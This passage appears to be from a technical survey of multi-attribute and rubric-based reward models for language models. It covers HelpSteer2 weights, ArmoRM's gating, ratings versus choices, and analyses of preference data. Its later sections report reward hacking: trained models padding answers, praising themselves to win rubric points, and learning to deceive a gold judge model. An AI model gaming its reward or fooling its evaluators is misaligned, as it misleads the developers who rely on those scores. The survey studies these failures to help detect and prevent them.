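If the annotators gave a response 3 for helpfulness, the squared error adds 0.25 to the loss when the network predicts 2.5 and 4 when it predicts 1.

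Training with squared error ties the scores to the 0 to 4 scale, so a predicted helpfulness of 3 should mean "mostly helpful" whatever the prompt. Developers can therefore filter training data by a fixed threshold. Bradley-Terry scores are only relative, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt might be worse than a response that scores 2 on another.

Ranking responses requires combining the attribute scores into a single number. Wang and colleagues trained two networks, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 340 billion, and searched for the attribute weights that gave the best results on RewardBench. This benchmark has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a model's score is based on how often it ranks the better response higher.

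| Attribute | Weight, 70B network | Weight, 340B network |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

These weights give higher scores to short answers in expert language. In the guidelines' example about religious comments, the answer "No" is rated 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, in the order of the table, and the full sentence is rated 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. If the 70B network reproduced these ratings exactly, "No" would score 7.6 and the sentence 6.7. Compared with the sentence, "No" gains 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.80 for brevity, but loses 0.55 for simpler language.

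It is hard to see why a simple "No" should lose points for simplicity. The weights came from a search for accuracy on the same benchmark then used to evaluate the networks, not from anyone's view of what users want. Five weights are too few to store the answers to thousands of tasks, but the search can still fit them to general tendencies in the benchmark, such as a preference for shorter answers.

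In June 2024, the 340B network led RewardBench with 92.0 percent, a ranking that is long out of date. The same experiments also compared training datasets on a single base model, Llama 3 70B. It scored 88.8 percent when trained on HelpSteer2, 79.1 on the volunteer-made Open Assistant, 73.9 on HH-RLHF and 66.1 on the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 have the same five attributes but their results differ by 22.7 points, so splitting the judgement into attributes is not enough to produce a good model. The prompts, the responses and the care taken over the ratings must account for most of that gap.

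### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

The NVIDIA networks use the same five weights for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a separate team at two US universities, argued in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little when it asks for help with mathematics. Their model, ArmoRM, has three parts.

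The first part produces 19 attribute scores. The team took an ordinary preference model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on pairwise choices, and froze it. They used linear regression, run on a CPU, to fit a linear layer that turns the model's internal features into the scores.

ArmoRM's training ratings came from eight datasets. Five attributes come from HelpSteer and five from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. Another five concern code, one is safety, and three are overall scores from other datasets. The team rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1. Most responses had ratings for only a few attributes, so the team left the missing ones out of the regression. ArmoRM has two helpfulness scores because HelpSteer's human annotators and GPT-4 followed different rubrics.

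The second part corrects for length. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each. They chose each multiple, λ, so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Suppose two responses score 0.70 and 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.8 and 0.4 for verbosity. If λ is 0.3, the corrected helpfulness scores are 0.46 and 0.53, so the less verbose response now scores higher.

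The third part is a gate, a small network that reads the prompt's features and outputs 19 weights. None of the weights can be negative, and they add up to 1. The combined score for a response y to a prompt x is:

R(x, y) = sum over the 19 attributes of gᵢ(x) × (rᵢ(x, y) − λᵢ × verbosity(x, y))

Here gᵢ(x) is the weight for attribute i and rᵢ(x, y) is the uncorrected score. The team used the Bradley-Terry formula to train the gate on ten datasets of preference pairs, keeping the other parts fixed.

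The next example uses invented numbers and only two attributes, helpfulness and safety. The scores are the same for both prompts, but the gate weights helpfulness at 0.9 and safety at 0.1 for a question about algebra, and helpfulness at 0.3 and safety at 0.7 for a question about mixing cleaning products.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Combined score, algebra | Combined score, cleaning products |
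|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The model prefers A for the algebra question and B for the question about cleaning products. No fixed pair of weights could do both.

Because the weights can't be negative, the gate can ignore complexity when a child asks a question, but it can't directly reward simpler language. The length correction is the same for every prompt, although Cao and colleagues found that the more verbose response was usually preferred in some datasets and usually rejected in others. The correction can also remove a real advantage if longer answers score higher because they contain more useful information. A developer can read the weights for any prompt but can't see why the gate produced them.

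On RewardBench in 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 percent, compared with 83.6 percent for the preference model that supplied its frozen network. Wang and colleagues credit both the attributes and the gate. But ArmoRM was also trained on many more ratings and preference pairs, and they don't report results for a version with fixed attribute weights, so it isn't clear how much the gate contributed.

*reward-lens* compared the internal components of ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward, a single-score model of the same size. For each model, it listed the ten components that contributed most to the score on each of four kinds of preference pair (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity). It then measured the overlap between two of a model's lists as the number of components on both, divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.82 to 1.00 for Skywork-Reward and 0.43 to 0.67 for ArmoRM, so ArmoRM seems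 to rely on different components for different qualities.

This is weak evidence that attribute training separates qualities inside a network. ArmoRM's network learned from pairwise choices and stayed frozen during attribute training, so the difference must come from the layers added on top or from the network the team started with. In the study, a component's contribution also did not predict how much the score changed when the researchers replaced that component's activity.

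### Ratings compared with choices

Attribute models and ordinary preference models usually differ in their training data as well as their methods, which makes them hard to compare. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. After rating both responses to a HelpSteer2 prompt, NVIDIA's annotators also chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Filtering left 7,118 pairs. The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on either the ratings or the choices.

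It tested two ways of using the strength of a preference. The more successful one multiplies the usual Bradley-Terry penalty by 1, 2 or 3, depending on that strength. If the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher, the penalty is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Ratings on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
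| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Choices, with the penalty multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then choices multiplied by strength | 93.7% |

The best model trained only on ratings and the best trained only on choices score 0.3 points apart. With about 3,000 tasks, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so this difference could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information the annotators gave.

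The first two rows matter more for multi-attribute rubrics. Training on all five attributes did slightly worse than training on helpfulness alone, which is a holistic score. The difference is too small to show that the extra attributes did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. This casts doubt on the explanation in the earlier HelpSteer2 paper, where Wang and colleagues attributed part of their model's success to learning verbosity separately from quality. Separate scores still let a developer see why a response did badly, but they require choosing weights, which a single score does not.

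Annotators also explained their choices in writing, which made it possible to test whether reasons help. A model trained to write a justification before naming the winner scored 88.1 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a model trained only to name the winner. The annotators had little guidance on how to write their reasons, and more structured explanations might work better.

The last row of the table suggests that ratings and choices contain different information. Two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even if one is better. When the two helpfulness ratings were equal, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases. Choices capture these small differences, while ratings show whether both responses were good or both bad. Training on choices scored 92.7 percent when it started from the original Llama model and 93.7 percent when it started from the helpfulness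 model. Extending the change this training made to the network's parameters by about half, a technique called extrapolation, raised the score to 94.1 percent, the highest on RewardBench in October 2024.

### Training one network on both

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network on preference comparisons and attribute scores at the same time. The network has two output layers on top of shared internal features, one for a single preference score and one for the attribute scores. The loss is the Bradley-Terry penalty for the preference score plus the squared error of the attribute scores.

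The two parts can use different prompts and responses. This is useful because choices are cheaper to collect than careful ratings on several attributes.

Each task might help the other by changing the shared features. Predicting attributes forces the network to represent differences that a single choice doesn't reveal, so it may rely less on shortcuts such as length. A large set of choices can in turn teach the network what good responses look like, which a few thousand rated responses may be too few to do.

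Zhang and colleagues also offer two mathematical arguments. The first shows that, under certain conditions, the average attribute score is at least c times the preference score, minus a constant. A high preference score therefore guarantees a minimum average attribute score if c is large enough. But their conditions require only that c is not negative, and if it is close to zero, the preference score barely affects that minimum. A higher minimum also doesn't ensure that the attribute scores rank two responses correctly. The second argument shows that joint training reduces error when data is plentiful. It assumes that the same internal features are ideal for both tasks, which is part of what the experiments need to establish.

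The experiments used two fairly small models and two datasets. One dataset combined 400,000 preference pairs with UltraFeedback's ratings, and the other combined 40,000 pairs with HelpSteer2's. The table shows how well the average of the attribute scores did on RewardBench.

| Model and number of pairs | Trained on ratings only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | 50.6% | 63.6% |
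| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs | 66.0% | 79.9% |

The preference score also improved. With Gemma 2B, it rose from 68.2 to 72.8 percent with 400,000 pairs and from 64.2 to 71.0 percent with 40,000. But the set-up with 400,000 pairs got only 45.5 percent of the benchmark's hard chat pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

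The gains for the attribute scores are large, but the models trained on ratings alone were already weak. In the HelpSteer2 rows, both versions average all five scores equally, so verbosity raises a response's score, whereas NVIDIA's weights penalise it. The gains for the preference score could partly come from training on more responses, regardless of the type of label. A fairer test would convert the attribute ratings into ordinary preference pairs and add them to the comparison model's training data.

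Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter version with a gate like ArmoRM's. It matched ArmoRM's RewardBench score of 90.4 percent with about 20,000 rated responses, compared with ArmoRM's 585,000. The two models also started from different networks and were trained on different preference pairs. Still, the result suggests that a small set of careful human ratings can be enough when there are also many preference pairs to train on.

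### Which attributes reward models represent

A RewardBench score shows how often a reward model picks the better response, but not which qualities it detects. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that tests for harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes. For each attribute, the researchers freeze a reward model and train a small classifier to predict the human label from the model's internal features. If the classifier does well, the features contain information about that attribute. The benchmark has an easy version with two labels, such as correct and incorrect, and a hard version with three.

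GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best average in the main results, with 79.6 percent on the easy version and 67.0 percent on the hard one. A baseline built on the same Llama model reached 75.2 and 62.0 percent. No model ranked high on every attribute. Correctness was especially difficult, and the best result with three labels was 51.5 percent. Reward models may represent factual accuracy poorly, although errors in the human labels also limit any classifier's performance.

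The averages probably overstate what the models represent. On the easy version, five models have the same accuracy for complexity, 90.9 percent, and none exceeds 91.1. Three have the same accuracy for verbosity, 82.2 percent. Unrelated models would produce identical figures if their classifiers always gave the most common label, in which case a score of 90.9 percent would not show whether a model can recognize complex language.

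A successful classifier also doesn't show that the model uses the information. A network's features could record exactly how verbose a response is while its final layer ignores verbosity. The classifier doesn't show whether the model rewards or penalizes verbosity, either.

Huo and colleagues also tested whether MRMBench predicts how useful a reward model is for training. They trained ten reward models, using two base models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and used each one to train the same assistant. For every attribute, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy on the hard version and the assistant's win rate was above 0.8. More preference data could improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that representing an attribute better caused the higher win rates. Comparing reward models trained on equal amounts of data would be a stronger test.

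The features can also help detect when a reward model's score may be unreliable. The researchers grouped labelled responses by their features and measured how far each new response was from the nearest group. During training, they discarded responses that were too far from every group. The assistant's win rate was 62.5 percent with this filter, 57.3 without it, and 54.3 when they discarded the same number of responses at random. Each win rate comes from a single training run, but the random comparison makes it unlikely that discarding data helped in itself.

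## What happens when responses are selected or trained by the combined score

Selecting the response that a preference model scores highest out of many tends to favor responses whose scores are too high. Go and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether compositional preference models are less prone to this than ordinary ones.

They sampled 20,000 comparisons each from HH-RLHF and SHP. On each dataset they fitted two compositional models, one with GPT-3.5 as the judge and one with the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same Flan-T5 as an ordinary preference model. A smaller Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters then generated 256 responses to each of 100 new prompts, and the preference models selected from these.

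### Agreement between models trained on separate data

The first test used two models of the same type, A and B, each trained on its own 10,000 comparisons. Model A picked the best of n responses, and Go and colleagues measured how much higher A scored that response than B did.

Selection tends to widen this gap because it favors responses that A overrates, and the effect grows with the number of responses. Suppose both models' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The response A scores highest out of 16 will get about 1.8 from A on average and 0.8 times that from B, a gap of about 0.35. With 256 responses, A's top score rises to about 2.8 and the gap to 0.56.

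The compositional models stayed much closer to each other than the ordinary models did, even when Flan-T5's scores were used to select from 256 responses. They agreed consistently with more than about 500 comparisons, while the ordinary models agreed poorly, especially with little data.

This supports the argument for fitting few weights, but it isn't evidence for splitting the judgement into attributes. A model that used only a helpfulness score would do even better on this test. Different training data could change its one weight, but the model would rank responses in the same order as long as that weight stayed positive. Two compositional models also share a judge, so they can agree on a response that the judge overrates.

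In a related comparison without the shared judge, two reference models selected the responses. These were ordinary preference models trained on much larger datasets. The compositional models' scores stayed closer to the reference scores than the other ordinary models' scores did.

### Tracking a gold preference model

The second test followed Gao and colleagues in using a "gold" preference model in place of people. The reference models served as the gold models and labelled the training comparisons. Go and colleagues trained new models on these labels, used them to select responses, and averaged the gold scores of the selected responses at each n. The table shows the rank correlation between the average gold score and the selecting model's own average score as n grew.

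| Selecting model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 as judge | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Ordinary preference model | 0.665 | 0.057 |

A model's own average score normally rises with n, so a correlation near 1 means the gold score rose almost every time too. The ordinary model's correlation of 0.057 on SHP means that stronger selection raised its own score but had almost no consistent effect on the gold score.

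The GPT-3.5 results are less impressive than they look because that model selected from at most 16 responses, and overoptimization usually appears under stronger selection. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the gains, so a gold score that rose by a tiny amount at each step would still produce a correlation of 1.

Overoptimization still occurred with the compositional models, but the gold score began to diverge from the model's own score later than with the ordinary model. Gao and colleagues' experiments used up to 60,000 responses per prompt, and it is unknown how a compositional model would perform at that level.

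### Which responses Claude 2 preferred

In the third test, Claude 2 judged the best-of-16 response against a random response. The table shows how often the selected response won, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method of selection | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 as judge | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 as judge | 74.2% (3.4) | 58.0% (4.5) |
| Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone | 70.7% (3.0) | not reported |
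| Ordinary model built on Flan-T5 | 58.8% (3.0) | 56.4% (3.7) |
| Reference model, trained on more data | 82.9% (5.0) | 61.9% (6.0) |

On HH-RLHF, the helpfulness question alone accounted for 11.9 points of the Flan-T5 compositional model's 15.4-point lead over the ordinary model, and the other 3.5 points were within the margin of error. The six most important inputs did as well as all 14. On SHP, the compositional model's lead was 1.6 points, well within the margin of error.

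The GPT-3.5 model did better on both datasets, but those results come from a single trial. Go and colleagues don't report a result for GPT-3.5's helpfulness score alone, so it isn't clear whether the improvement came from the attributes or from a stronger judge. Judge strength did matter, since the win rate rose steadily when they increased the Flan-T5 judge from 80 million to 3 billion parameters.

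The reference model's 82.9 percent shows that an ordinary preference model can do as well as a compositional one if it has enough data. This result supports using a prompted judge when preference data is scarce.

Go and colleagues chose Claude 2 as the judge because it hadn't scored the attributes, and they averaged its scores over both orders of the responses. But its prompt covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, which are all attributes in the rubric. This overlap may have favoured responses that the rubric selected. The paper lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

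### Watching which attributes rise

Go and colleagues also plotted the average score on each attribute as n grew. Scores for detail and consideration of context rose more than scores for readability. At larger values of n, the score for context began to rise faster and finished highest.

With an ordinary preference model, a developer would see only one rising score. With a separate curve for each attribute, the developer can see that selection is mostly adding detail, and can read some of the selected responses to check whether the extra detail is useful. If it isn't, the developer can lower the weight for detail or select from fewer responses.

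However, the curves show the judge's scores, so they don't reveal the judge's errors. If the judge mistakes confident inventions for facts, the factuality curve will rise as the responses get worse. Someone still has to check a sample of the selected responses without relying on the judge.

### Fixed general rubrics as a training reward

Go and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning, which is a harder test of the combined score than selection because the assistant can discover ways of scoring well that were absent from its original responses.

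In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a short general rubric. For every prompt, GPT-4o-mini answered the same equally weighted yes/no questions about whether the response was correct, complete, concise and practically helpful. The model did worse than models trained with checklists written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues explain that general criteria miss what a particular question requires.

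Part of the gap may come from how the experiment was set up. The medical test, HealthBench, grades responses on criteria written for each conversation, which suits models trained in a similar way. Four equally weighted yes/no questions also allow only five different rewards. The training method, GRPO, generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its responses get the same reward. Go and colleagues' longer list and 10-point scales would produce fewer ties.

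General criteria have also helped train a large commercial model. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes how the model compared pairs of its own responses on three core criteria:

- **Clarity and relevance:** the response is succinct but fully addresses what the user wants.
- **Conversational fluency and engagement:** the response keeps a natural dialogue going and suits its tone to the context.
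- **Objective and grounded interaction:** the response avoids flattery and commentary on the question itself.

Moonshot added two rules against exploiting the rubric. Responses must not begin by praising the user or the question, and must not explain why they are good answers. People wrote further criteria for some prompts. No fixed formula combined the criteria, because the model could weigh them against its own judgement. Factual accuracy was not one of the three core criteria, although a separate judge model checked for unsupported claims.

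The report acknowledges that this rubric may favour confident answers even when the truth is uncertain. The rules discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the core criteria reward a single clear answer. A developer can predict this bias by reading the rubric, which would be much harder with an ordinary preference model.

In July 2025, more than 3,000 votes placed Kimi K2 fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena, a public site where people choose between anonymous responses. But Moonshot doesn't report how the model would have done without the rubric, so we can't tell from the ranking how much the rubric helped.

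*OPD Before RL* (2026) provides separate evidence that responses can earn points by praising themselves. It examined trained responses that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. Their scores fell when a judge regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims alone. For 41.2 percent of prompts, all eight responses from one trained model received full marks, so the rubric no longer distinguished between them.

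### Judge errors and missing criteria

A rubric score can rise more than quality does, either because the judge applies the criteria badly or because the criteria leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures both problems. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen models on medical and science questions, with a checklist for each prompt. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the reward in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, gave it in others. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the judges' verdicts.

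To measure judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three checking models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during medical training and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

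About a third of the errors involved a criterion that required two things when the response contained only one. Double-barrelled wording therefore causes confusion and creates a weakness that training can exploit. Better wording can help, but only partly. When *PReMISE* refined a set of rubrics, the share of responses that got high scores by exploiting them fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent.

A better judge did not solve the problem of missing criteria. For the medical model trained with the strong judge, the three frontier models compared its responses with those of the original model. When they used the checklist, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the checklist, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. They also rated both models on scales from 1 to 7:

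| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90 percent of the weight in the checklists rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 percent rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones.

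Correctness, relevance and conciseness all fell, and Go and colleagues' rubric includes all three. Adding a few such general attributes to these checklists might therefore supply the penalties they lack, but only if the judge noticed the false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Cheap points in a weighted sum

The way the scores are added up can also cause trouble. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical prompts with a weighted sum of yes/no criteria. In one test, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that doctors had written for the case. One of them was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

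A weighted sum encourages this behaviour because easy points count as much as difficult ones. A reminder to drink water may earn the same reward as a correct decision about whether a patient needs an ambulance. Before any training, the researchers tested this by editing answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase caused.

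They then trained models on the same criteria, combined in different ways. The table shows two HealthBench scores. Coverage measures performance on criteria specific to each conversation, like those used in training. Appropriateness measures performance on doctors' criteria not used in training.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
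| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter responses | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Changing the way the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the responses recovered almost none. Asking for one overall score worked best, so it may be better for the judge to make a single overall judgement, even when using a checklist. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results by showing the judge a full checklist and asking for one score from 1 to 10. Still, every trained model in the table ended far below the original on appropriateness.

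The effect depended on the task. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In dialogue and writing, two judge models that saw no rubric preferred the trained model. Medicine therefore seems unusually bad, and the dialogue results are more relevant to a general assistant.

Go and colleagues' model also uses a weighted sum, but its attribute scores are harder to raise by adding a sentence. A judge that scores factuality has to consider the whole response, so an extra true statement shouldn't cancel out a false one. A higher score for detail can still offset a low score for factuality.

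### Tracking separate scores during training

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) applied the idea behind Go and colleagues' attribute curves to reinforcement learning. They sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five groups: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the total score kept rising, but the score for communication style stopped improving.

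The style score hid a steady decline on the conciseness criteria, which made up about a third of the style group's weight. The model was listing redundant or irrelevant material to satisfy more of the other criteria. The score for a broad attribute can stay level while one of the qualities it covers gets worse, so developers need to watch narrow attributes too.

Xia and colleagues found that scores on the most heavily weighted groups of criteria improved at the expense of the others. To correct this, they compare responses to the same prompt on each group separately, standardize those scores, and average them with equal weights, so that having more criteria no longer gives a group more influence.

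They compared this with *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a method that randomly leaves out criteria when calculating the reward so that the model can't rely on any one of them. The table gives win rates on the Arena-Hard 2.0 benchmark.

| Training reward | Best win rate | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Weighted sum | 70.8% | 67.4% |
| Weighted sum, half the criteria dropped | 72.7% | 69.5% |
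| Equal weight for each group | 74.3% | 72.5% |

Even the plain weighted sum improved the model overall, though the decline late in training cancelled part of the gain. Equal weights helped most but did not eliminate the decline. On medical prompts, where the weights were already more balanced, equal weights did about as well as dropping criteria.

### Whether the final judge can be trusted

These studies measure quality with other judge models, but training can also produce responses that those models overrate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller judges on scores from a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then used the smaller judges to train assistants. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, their scores for the assistant rose while the gold judge's fell. Giving these judges rubrics written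 by the gold judge did not produce strong assistants either.

Assistants trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got high scores from the gold judge, but when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the assistants had learned to deceive it instead of answering well. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also won around 90 percent of comparisons in Arena-Hard's creative writing section, which GPT-4.1 judged. A high gold score is therefore weak evidence of quality unless someone reads the responses.

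Judge models can often disagree with people even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts per item compared a rubric-trained model's responses with a reference model's on 100 samples. The majority verdict of three judge models matched the experts' majority 69.2 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 alone matched it 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. These judges were stricter than the experts about whether a response met a criterion, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge was too generous.

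Testing the rubric against human judgments before training is one way to lower the risk. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) accepted a rubric only if it ranked rewritten texts in the order experts preferred and its scores followed human quality labels on new pairs. During training, the reward and the scores from a separate panel of judges rose together. This is a better sign than a rising reward alone, but a check before training can't cover responses the assistant learns to write later.

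## Attributes found in preference data or written for each prompt

Developers can't use a fixed list of attributes to directly reward or reveal a quality that nobody thought to include, such as using bullet points or refusing a request. They can instead search preference data for attributes that predict people's choices, or have a language model write new criteria for every prompt.

### Searching preference data for attributes

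Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start without any list of attributes. Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its content and style. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives the difference between them. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for a typical pair.
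2. A language model reads five pairs with high values on a feature and describes what separates the responses, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.
3. For each remaining feature, a logistic regression estimates how it affects the chance that people choose a response, controlling for the difference in word count.

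Only the third step uses people's choices. The first two show which preferences a dataset could measure. For example, if both responses in every pair take a secular view, no analysis of the dataset can reveal whether people prefer secular or religious answers.

Participants in two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, got the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses come from one model, prompted to write four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice.

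Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766. By the paper's calculation, the features achieved 67 percent of the reward model's gain over chance (the two averages alone give 65 percent). The named features therefore miss a good deal of what the reward model learned. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so these figures are not a good measure of how well the method finds preferences for correctness.

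Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. A judge model matched 60.4 percent of these explanations to at least one of the roughly four features active for that pair, compared with 33.3 percent for four inactive features picked at random. The features often correspond to reasons people give, but many of the matches could be due to chance.

An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI by Findeis and colleagues, prompts a language model to propose principles that explain the choices in preference pairs, then groups and tests the proposals. Movva and colleagues compared ten attributes from each method on each of five datasets. Of their own 50 attributes, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both sets into the same regression, the numbers fell to 34 and 21, so each set had predictive information that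 the other lacked. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as answering the question directly and specifically.

### Attributes that win in one dataset and lose in another

The table shows how some of the discovered attributes affected the win rate, in percentage points, after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Attribute | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the user's request | −31 |
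| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit (a later version of SHP) | uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |

These figures compare pairs in which the first response has more of the attribute with pairs in which the second does. In LMArena, a change of −31 points means a refusing response wins about 35 times in 100, and the other response wins about 65.

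LMArena's users usually voted against refusals, often choosing harmful content instead, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred responses that turned down unethical requests. Responses with jokes did better on Reddit and LMArena but worse in HH-RLHF. If a developer merges such datasets and fits one weight per attribute, the opposing preferences could cancel out and leave a weight near zero, even though people in both datasets cared about the attribute.

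An attribute can also predict choices without being the reason for them. Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the figure for sustainability and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so the figure is not evidence that the annotators disliked environmental advice. A preference model that learned a negative weight for sustainability might penalise a good answer to a question about reducing energy use.

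### Correcting the labels

Once a discovered attribute has a name, developers can decide whether to reward it. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the corrected data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Accuracy on the other questions did not change significantly.

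The original model did much worse than guessing on the safety questions, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The method found the pairs responsible for this, and the researchers decided that the users' votes were a poor guide. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

Accommodating other differences between people may be harmless. In Community Alignment, annotators disagreed most about whether responses should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Fitting a personal weight for this attribute improved predictions slightly, raising AUC by up to 1.1 percent after 16 conversations. A developer can personalise formatting without personalising political attributes.

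### Generated attributes compared with a hand-written list

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) tested whether generated attributes could replace Go and colleagues' list. GPT-4o proposed attributes by comparing 1,000 preferred responses from each dataset with other responses. The researchers removed near-duplicates, then added attributes one at a time, choosing whichever most helped a smaller language model predict the text of the responses. GPT-4 then scored the attributes, and the researchers fitted weights much as Go and colleagues had.

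The win rate in the table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the response that the preference model selected to one picked at random.

| Attributes | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues' 14 | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 generated | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 generated | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 generated | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

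With 14 attributes each, the generated list was as accurate as the hand-written one on SHP and 3.4 points less accurate on HH-RLHF. A list of 50 generated attributes was 2 points more accurate than the hand-written list on SHP and slightly less accurate on HH-RLHF, but it needs more than three times as many requests to the judge model. The win rates don't follow the accuracies, and on SHP the most accurate model had the lowest win rate. Bravansky and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, but standard errors in similar tests by Go and colleagues were 3 to 4 points or more.

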